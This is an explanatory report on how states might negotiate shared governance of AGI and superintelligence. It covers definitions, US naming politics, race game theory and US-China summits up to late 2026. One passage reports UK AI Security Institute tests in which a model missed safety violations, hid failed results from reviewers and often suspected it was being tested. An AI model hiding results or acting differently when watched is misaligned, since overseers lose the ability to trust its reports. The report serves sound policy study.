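# Negotiating shared governance of AGI and superintelligence between states

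## What AGI, superintelligence and shared governance mean in diplomacy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Shared governance of either means that states accept a common arrangement for it, which could range from a telephone line for warnings to a jointly owned laboratory. Presidents and prime ministers now discuss the subject because a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, are trying to build such systems, and because a failure or misuse in one country could hurt people in others. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how capable AI systems may be. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks, and the United Kingdom wants a wider agreement in 2027 through the G20, the group of large economies.

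A third common term is recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. This worries governments because it could turn AGI into superintelligence faster than they can negotiate.

### Why diplomats cannot borrow a definition

States have agreed on none of these definitions, and the ones in circulation would cover very different things.

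The Business Today article *'AI is like fake news'* describes a progression common in the AI field, from narrow AI, which does single tasks, through human-equivalent AGI, to a superintelligence that surpasses people in every domain. In an agreement, the word "every" would set a strict threshold. A system that designed pathogens and ran companies better than any human, but wrote mediocre novels, would fall outside a ban on superintelligence defined this way, so the ban would take effect only after dangerous systems already existed.

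A British opinion article, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), uses a lower threshold for superintelligence. It equates the term with "smarter-than-human AI" and describes the companies' goal as autonomous systems that outcompete people at *most* cognitive and economically valuable tasks, which is close to what many others call AGI. A ban based on this definition might apply years earlier than one with a higher threshold, and its scope would depend on which tasks the economy values.

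A third option, used in American law, is to set no minimum level of capability. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition seems to include programs that suggest films.

Even a well-drafted definition of AGI or superintelligence would be hard to agree on and apply. Any definition that compares machines with people needs a test, so the parties have to agree on the tasks, the human comparison group and the examiner. A developer may not learn that a model passes until it has built the model. The parties also want different thresholds, because the leading state has reason to set the threshold above what its own companies can do, while a trailing state has reason to set it just below that level. Negotiators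 who want a limit therefore tend to look for something they can count, such as compute, the computing work used to train a model.

### "Super intelligence" as the American word for all AI

The Trump administration made the vocabulary harder to use in September 2026. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt "super intelligence" instead, according to *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao. He complained that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

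A week later he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their non-statutory documents. Under the order, the full text of which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term for now covers exactly the technologies in section 9401(3), so official American usage includes the film recommender in "super intelligence".

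That meaning may change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. Only Congress can enact one, and the order does not require the White House to publish the draft, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The campaign for the term "super intelligence" continues. Trump announced on 29 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it compulsory, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), but neither the commission nor the White House immediately explained how.

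Washington and Beijing have given different accounts of whether China accepted the term "superintelligence". After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and stated that both leaders had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese list of results, which Zaobao reproduces, calls it a "China-US artificial intelligence dialogue". When a reporter asked about the discrepancy, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China attaches importance to the American position and "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. That reply stops short of adopting the phrase, and Chinese official texts have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

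A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" might cover chatbots, military drones, hacking tools or systems far beyond human ability, and its title doesn't specify which. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported an understanding from the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Here "SI" means AI in general, including the AI that armed forces already have, whereas the technical term refers to machines that nobody has built. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, without going into a definition, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That report alone doesn't make clear which sense he meant.

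This confusion could cause serious problems in a draft agreement. A computer scientist would read "The parties shall not develop super intelligence" as a narrow ban, but under the executive order's use of the term, it would ban nearly all AI. Trump declared in a November post that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The post seems to have been about data centers, so reading it as a rejection of limits on superhuman systems, or as an endorsement of building them, would be a mistake. It is probably safest for drafters to leave the term out of the operative clauses and describe the system or activity directly.

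### Why governments have come to treat it as urgent

On 29 November 2026 the two heads of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that director Henry de Zoete and research director Nate Burnikell told him there are no known methods for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but they qualified it with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". A negotiator who cites the conclusion without this caveat overstates its certainty. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for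 global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that Burnham read the caveat aloud to a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

A change in how companies do research lies behind the letter. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI, its main competitor, valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity. Faisal notes that both figures come from the companies and that nobody independent has audited them. The figures also measure different things. OpenAI's is the value it puts on its use of agents, which is little evidence of what the agents achieve. Anthropic's, from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision, as rated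 by Anthropic's own models.

AISI's own tests address whether AI can be trusted to check AI. The institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts that contained known safety violations. The model missed them in 19 percent of the transcripts, and in 51 percent when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning written out before an answer. It also hid failed results from reviewers. In 85 percent of runs it suspected it was being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If developers hand more of the checking to such systems while research speeds up, oversight weakens as the amount of work to oversee grows.

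None of this amounts to a self-sustaining loop, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor and removing the people would not slow progress. De Zoete and Burnikell described such a loop as a prospect that "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) says only that the world "could be approaching" the moment when development involves little or no human input. Anthropic's figure also suggests that the loop has not arrived, since AI did not lead about three quarters of the work.

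The work that humans still do limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, AI did its part instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. This calculation is rough, since AI also helps with work it does not lead and Anthropic's measure may not track time. But it explains why a rising share can look harmless at first, because the speedup grows slowly at low shares and steeply at high ones. The share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

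### The instruments

Governments record what they agree, or claim to have agreed, in several forms, and news reports tend to call all of them "deals".

A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, which the other side has not signed and may dispute. After the Shenzhen meeting, China published a readout promising greater cooperation on AI before Washington had published its own, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Outsiders can most safely rely on points that appear in both governments' readouts.

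A political declaration is a text that several governments adopt jointly but that is not legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. A state that ignores such a declaration faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what a state may build. One example is the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September, through which each is to warn the other of a dangerous AI event. The channel still lacks detail. Stan observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

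In American usage, an executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty. One example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave their navies rules for avoiding collisions and provocations.

A treaty, in the American sense, needs that Senate vote, as did the 1987 treaty in which the same two countries gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. International law treats both forms as binding, but they differ in how hard it is to get an agreement through domestic politics and how easily a later president can leave it.

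### Four degrees of shared governance

Proposals for shared governance can usefully be sorted by how much control a state gives up. The form of an agreement does not determine this, since a treaty can require only an annual meeting and a non-binding declaration can announce a total ban.

The lightest degree of shared governance is exchanging information: states tell each other about risks and accidents, but each keeps full control of its own developers. The US-China dialogue and the incident channel are examples. Kratsios has said he wants to stop there. In a post that Stan quotes, he wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

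Under common rules, states hold their developers to the same duties but do not limit what they may build. Burnham mostly proposes rules of this kind. He wants humans to be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers to disclose risks, report incidents quickly and be checked by independent experts, and safeguards to keep AI from bad actors. A treaty can also set common rules. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called in September for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. In a letter quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, he stressed that he did not mean a ban on innovation.

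Common limits forbid an activity to everyone, whatever precautions they take. The LabourList article supports one such limit, an international prohibition on developing superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Jones uses the same word and is also alarmed, but would let a careful developer continue.

Common ownership is the most extensive form of shared governance. States would jointly build or hold the most capable systems, and no national program would compete with the joint one. The usual precedent is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 that would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority but was never adopted.

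The missing definition matters more as states share more governance. Two governments can exchange warnings about "AI incidents" with only a loose idea of what the term covers, and can settle doubtful cases by telephone. Common rules require at least a list of the developers who must obey them. A limit requires a threshold that both sides can identify before anyone crosses it, and joint ownership requires an inventory of what the owners hold and what everyone else must do without. "Super intelligence" in the American sense is tolerable for exchanging warnings but close to useless for the other three purposes.

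### The three governments in December 2026

In early December the United States supports talks and opposes anything it regards as global governance. Before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave "super intelligence" "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. His administration has nonetheless accepted the incident channel and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions. Xi, by contrast, told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That position is compatible with common rules or even limits, but it commits China to neither. Beijing also objects to the restrictions on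 remote access to advanced chips that Washington issued three days before the meeting. The United Kingdom asks for the most. Burnham wants the G20 to agree common rules in a "Manchester Compact" under the British presidency in 2027, and AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the group's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. None of the three governments proposes a ceiling on AI capability in these statements.

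## Judging whether an agreement serves a state's interest

A government has reason to sign an agreement if it expects to do better with it than without it. It has reason to keep the agreement only if complying also serves it better than cheating. Arguments about AI treaties often confuse these two tests. One side argues that everyone would gain from restraint and the other that everyone would be tempted to cheat, though both claims can be true at once.

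### An invented race between two states

This example and its numbers are invented. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. Winning the race is worth 100 points to a state, losing it 20, joint restraint 70, and a catastrophe that ruins both 0. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is p, and each has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. If only one races, the risk is q, which is lower than p because a lone racer has time to be careful, and that state wins unless catastrophe strikes.

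Suppose p is 20 percent and q is 10 percent. If both states race, each expects 0.8 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 48 points. If only one races, it expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 points and the other expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. The right-hand column shows the same calculations with p at 50 percent and q at 40 percent.

| What the states do | Payoff at lower risk | Payoff at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 48 | 30 |
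| This state races alone | 90 | 60 |
| This state restrains alone | 18 | 12 |
| Both restrain | 70 | 70 |

At lower risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 90 beats 70 and 48 beats 18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 48 although both would prefer the 70 they would get by both holding back. At higher risk, a state does better to hold back if its rival does, because 70 beats 60, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state only if it puts the probability that its rival will hold back above 18/28, or about 64 percent.

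The temptation to cheat depends on q, not p. Racing alone beats joint restraint when 100 × (1 − q) exceeds 70, or when q is below 30 percent. A government can therefore fear a two-sided race and still cheat if it thinks its own secret project would be safe. Warnings about "the race" help an agreement most if they also convince leaders that winning alone would be dangerous.

The value assigned to catastrophe also matters. In the example, catastrophe is only 20 points worse than losing, but many people would put extinction much further below defeat. If a government values catastrophe at −250, racing alone at 10 percent risk is worth 65 points, and the lower-risk case becomes a stag hunt even though the estimated danger hasn't changed.

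Detection can make restraint the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Let d be the chance that a rival catches a cheat early enough to start racing too. A caught cheat ends up in a mutual race worth 48, and an uncaught one gets 90, so cheating is worth 90 − 42d on average. This is less than the 70 from mutual restraint once d exceeds 20/42, or about 48 percent, so an inspection system that caught half of all secret projects in time would be just enough.

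But the rival has to catch the cheating in time. If the cheating state keeps a head start that gives it a 75 percent chance of winning the renewed race, that race is worth 64 points to it, and the chance of detection has to exceed 77 percent to deter it. If the head start raises its chance of winning above about 84 percent, even certain detection won't deter it, and the agreement needs some penalty beyond a return to racing.

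The example makes several simplifying assumptions. The states are equals, they choose once, each knows what the other stands to gain, and neither attacks the other. There are no companies, elections or third countries, and only one deal is possible. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions.

### Short timelines and unequal rivals

A model from RAND, an American research organization, gives a formula for determining which of the two games applies. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write A for the value of reaching AGI first, B for the value of coming second, and c for the expected harm to both countries if either accelerates. A country that keeps a steady pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, and a game in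 which mutual restraint can hold if it is smaller. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 10 percent, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the expected harm exceeds 32 points.

They then let the race run over many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, each country earns ordinary returns from its AI industry. If countries choose a pace and stick to it, mutual restraint holds when the ordinary return from joint restraint exceeds the return from accelerating alone by at least the net temptation, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, times the odds that AGI arrives in the round. For a net temptation of 19 points, the required margin is 1 point when the chance of arrival is 5 percent and 19 points when it is 50 percent. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer, which favors agreeing early. However, joint restraint may currently earn less than accelerating alone, since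 companies make money by releasing better models sooner. In that case, restraint needs a shared harm large enough to outweigh the commercial loss too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and calculate how bad catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. They measure this harm, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything and the outcome depends closely on capability, two evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause once C exceeds about 1.6. Each would pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those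 values, each state prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

A leader far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest would pause unilaterally at a C of about 1.4, because it could probably win without cutting corners. The laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, even if the leader had paused. In this model, the state that is behind is therefore harder to bring into an agreement.

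The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to scrutinize the paper's further claim that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control as large. The paper's evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

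### When more information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that rivals who know more about each other can behave less safely. In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

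For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that learns it is weak skimps on safety to go faster. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead.

Openness can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill. With e and µ both at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, 78 percent when each team knows only its own, and 67 percent when all capabilities are public. General ignorance is always the safest of the three, but governments can hardly choose it.

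*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps is mostly concerned with wars that begin by miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues model accidents by hurried developers. More openness might therefore make such wars less likely but accidents more likely.

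Whether sharing information slows a race between states depends on what the information is about. If two governments compare their best models, they may learn that the race is close and speed up. If each learns that the other is keeping an agreement, they have less reason to race. However, inspectors who check compliance will often learn something about capability as well.

### Shifting power and hard bargaining

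Even a deal that both sides prefer to conflict can fail if one of them expects to become much stronger. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have analyzed this as a commitment problem. Suppose a leading state and its rival dispute 100 points. If the leader acts now, it causes a conflict that destroys 20 points, leaving the leader with 60 and the rival with 20. If it waits, the rival will catch up and be able to insist on 60, leaving the leader with 40. The rival would gladly promise the leader 65 forever, but once it was strong it could demand new terms, and no court could hold it to the old ones. The leader foresees this and acts now, which leaves both worse off than if the promise had been made and kept.

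AI could shift the balance of power between states in either direction. A halt might let the state that is behind catch up, and a breakout might make one side's earlier promises worthless. Promising to share the benefits of superintelligence afterwards is a weak remedy, because the owner would be overwhelmingly strong by the time it had to keep the promise. Stopping both sides before either has the decisive system is a better remedy.

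The size of the shift is open to dispute. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. That would require either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps working together with no realistic test beforehand, and the target could respond with decoys, hidden launchers or bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. North Korea is quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. If Fearon is right, coming second is worth more than most race models assume, and states have less reason to race or to attack a rival that is racing. Even so, Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was close to such a capability.

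A second difficulty is that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that games with two options per state are poor models of diplomacy, because there are always many possible agreements, and states that all prefer a deal to no deal still disagree about which one. Fearon accepts earlier theorists' view that a long future helps enforcement, because a state that expects to deal with its rival for decades has more to lose by cheating. But he adds that a long future also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms.

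Suppose a state gets 48 points a year without a deal, the deal on offer is worth 65 a year, and holding out for one year would raise the offer to 75. Over two years it should accept, since 130 beats 123. Over ten years it should hold out, since 723 beats 650. A permanent treaty on superintelligence might therefore take longer to negotiate than a two-year arrangement, and the delay is more dangerous than in a trade negotiation because the race continues in the meantime. An interim deal may be quicker to reach, but it gives each side less reason to comply as its end approaches.

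### Keeping the lead

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump's wish to leave "super intelligence" where it is is consistent with that position. Others doubt that any treaty would hold. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for one "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

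This position is stronger than its critics tend to admit. In the lower-risk case of the first example, a state with an 85 percent chance of winning expects 0.8 × (0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 20), or about 70.4 points, from a mutual race. That is slightly more than joint restraint offers, so the state would lose a little by signing a treaty, even one that nobody could break. But this holds only if the lead is large and the risk is modest. At the higher risk, even a state that was certain to win would expect only 50 points from racing.

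The objection to a unilateral halt also doesn't apply to a mutual one. Bessent's argument concerns hackers using existing models, a threat against which better defenses plainly help. It doesn't follow that a lead would protect the United States from a system its own laboratories had failed to control. Bessent himself sees no conflict between competing and agreeing on some points. He said the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition".

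### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants a race to superintelligence must believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But then a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have reason to steal the work or attack the data centers before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. Construction on that scale could not plausibly stay secret. And if China expected to win, the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

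If the project survived, its developers would still have to control the system. A decisive advantage implies very rapid improvement, which is when control is hardest. If they succeeded, the few people commanding the system would hold enormous power over their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

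Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt, and that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs in the opposite of the usual order, but the text requires this reading.) With those payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same, compared with 64 percent in this section's first example. Both percentages come from made-up payoffs, so neither is an estimate of the real threshold.

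The argument is most persuasive to people who accept its premises. Someone who expects AI to give a large but gradual advantage can doubt that it will be a decisive weapon and still want to be ahead. Concentrated power also harms citizens, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government would knowingly race. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the government doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. It would therefore choose to build. To change that choice, an agreement would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 percent.

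### Waiting until there is something to negotiate about

Many officials would say that superintelligence doesn't exist, may never exist, and is a poor subject for a treaty. Fearon's chapter supports part of this. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, and he warns that sensible policy becomes impossible if people may attribute any power to a future system. A premature agreement could restrict the wrong research and use up political goodwill. As an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the race, partly by making its AI industry more resilient, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

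The main argument for agreeing early is the commitment problem. Before anyone has superintelligence, each state can gain from an agreement that restricts its rival, but once one state has it, that state has little reason to sign. States have made such early agreements before. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country was known to have stationed them there.

Roussel and colleagues also reply that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive. When they double their measure of uncertainty, the level of C at which evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. A skeptic might fairly give this result little weight, because in their formulas one of the two states always wins. The measure captures doubt about who will win and how much speed helps, not doubt about whether anyone will succeed.

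Governments can also share an interest that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Fearon expects AI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and he compares the possible American and Chinese interest in preventing this with the Soviet-American interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects the American and Chinese interest to be harder to act on, because the same research has large civilian benefits and prohibited work is difficult to spot.

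### What a government has to believe

For a binding limit on development to be rational, a government has to believe several things at once:

- Without the deal, it would probably face a race that is worth less to it than joint restraint. A government that is confident of a safe victory does not believe this.
- Cheating would not pay, either because racing alone is too dangerous or because the rival would notice in time to respond.
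- The rival is likely enough to comply, whether from fear of the technology or fear of getting caught.
- The deal will not allow a shift in power that lets the rival tear it up later.
- Better terms are not worth the risk of waiting for them.

A state can judge that an agreement serves its interest without believing that superintelligence is near, or even probable. A modest chance can be enough if the harm would be large and the state would give up little by restraining itself.

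Lighter agreements require much less. A state that joins an exchange of incident warnings loses little if its rival stays silent. A government that expects to win the race, or that considers superintelligence a fantasy, may still want to be told when another country's AI agents are attacking its hospitals.

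## What leaders have agreed on advanced AI, from Woodside to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese presidents have met six times since November 2023 and discussed AI at no fewer than five of those meetings. None of the meetings produced a limit on what either country may build. The two sides have agreed only to hold talks, warn each other about accidents, and keep people in charge of some military decisions. A government can accept these lighter commitments without deciding whether it expects to win the AI race.

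### A test of a real result

Summit announcements often sound firmer than they are, so it helps to check each one for the same five things:

- a written text, published by at least one government, that states what the two sides agreed
- matching readouts, in which both governments describe the same commitment
- named officials who are responsible for carrying it out
- a date for the next step
- a follow-up that took place

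| Meeting | Written text on AI | Matching readouts | Named officials | Date | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes, in Geneva |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Unclear | No | No | None known |
| Busan, October 2025 | None from the US | Unclear | No | No | None known |
| Beijing, May 2026 | From China only | Partly | No | No | Yes, in New York |
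| Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, except for the name | Partly | By November | Unconfirmed |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | From China, in general terms | No | No | No | None known yet |

The test measures whether two governments acted together, not whether they made anyone safer. A secret understanding would fail it even if it worked well.

Some specialists would also object to the first item. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each side should use the AI talks to share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, adopt whatever it finds useful, and ask for nothing in return, rather than negotiate. If that is right, the lack of a signed text is not a failure. But this approach depends on the right people meeting regularly, so it makes the last three items more important.

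### Woodside and the Geneva talks

President Joe Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at a country estate in Woodside, California. According to the White House readout (archived by the American Presidency Project), they agreed that their governments should hold talks on reducing the risks of advanced AI and making it safer. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reported the same outcome in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called this a "modest deliverable" and considered the Chinese government's statement vaguer than the American one. Neither side made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

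The talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as a meeting for "setting up the table". The two governments published separate readouts and produced no joint statement, shared project or new rule. The American side called the discussion "candid and constructive" and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side also spoke politely of the discussion but objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI industry.

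The two delegations were not well matched. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from technology and planning agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the poor results, saying that American technical experts faced Chinese political officials and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs is more sympathetic and sees China's choice as a sign that Beijing treated AI talks, like climate talks before them, as a way to stabilize the whole relationship. Both accounts may be right, because a foreign ministry that wants calmer relations will naturally send diplomats, who are unlikely to know much about testing models.

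Woodside was still a small but real result, because the leaders promised talks and the talks happened. The two governments also agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs, but there is no public account of one before Biden left office in January 2025.

### Lima and the nuclear pledge

When Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden cited the Geneva talks as progress. He told Xi that the two countries had brought their experts together "to discuss risks and safety", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). The White House readout, archived by the American Presidency Project, also lists AI risks among the areas of cooperation the leaders reviewed.

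The new result was one sentence in which the leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had confirmed, at leader level and in formal language, that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

The pledge probably required little sacrifice from either side. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement, and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each country already thought the policy was wise. They argue that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Lima is therefore weak evidence that the two countries can trade concessions on AI, though it is better evidence that they can publicly agree on a red line, a use of AI that both rule out, when neither wants to cross it.

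The pledge had no follow-up date and no one in charge of it. Biden had two months left in office, and Xi was already telling him China was ready to work with the next administration. Many expected Trump's team to restart the AI talks, but according to Geopolitechs the team was lukewarm about them, and negotiations about AI came to focus on chip exports and access to computing power.

### Busan, where AI may not have come up

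Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, their first meeting in person in six years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes the outcome in detail. China promised, for example, to buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of the year and to suspend new controls on rare earths. The document also covers China's retaliation against American chip companies, but it does not mention AI safety or AI talks.

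AI's absence from the Busan fact sheet shows only that Washington did not count it among the results. The leaders may still have discussed it. The two governments released no joint statement, so observers had to piece the outcome together from Chinese statements and Trump's remarks, as CFR's *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles* explains. Half a year later, the White House also left AI out of its fact sheet on the Beijing summit, but Trump confirmed that he and Xi had discussed it.

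### Beijing, May 2026

An announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026 put AI back on the agenda. Anthropic said that its new Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for bilateral talks. Chinese officials at first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed.

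Before the trip, American officials were cautious about what it might achieve. One told reporters that they wanted to "open up a conversation" and see whether to establish a channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

The two governments then described the outcome differently. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, in reply to a question, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

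The United States confirmed this only in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribes. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that "we want to have some guardrails", but that these were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

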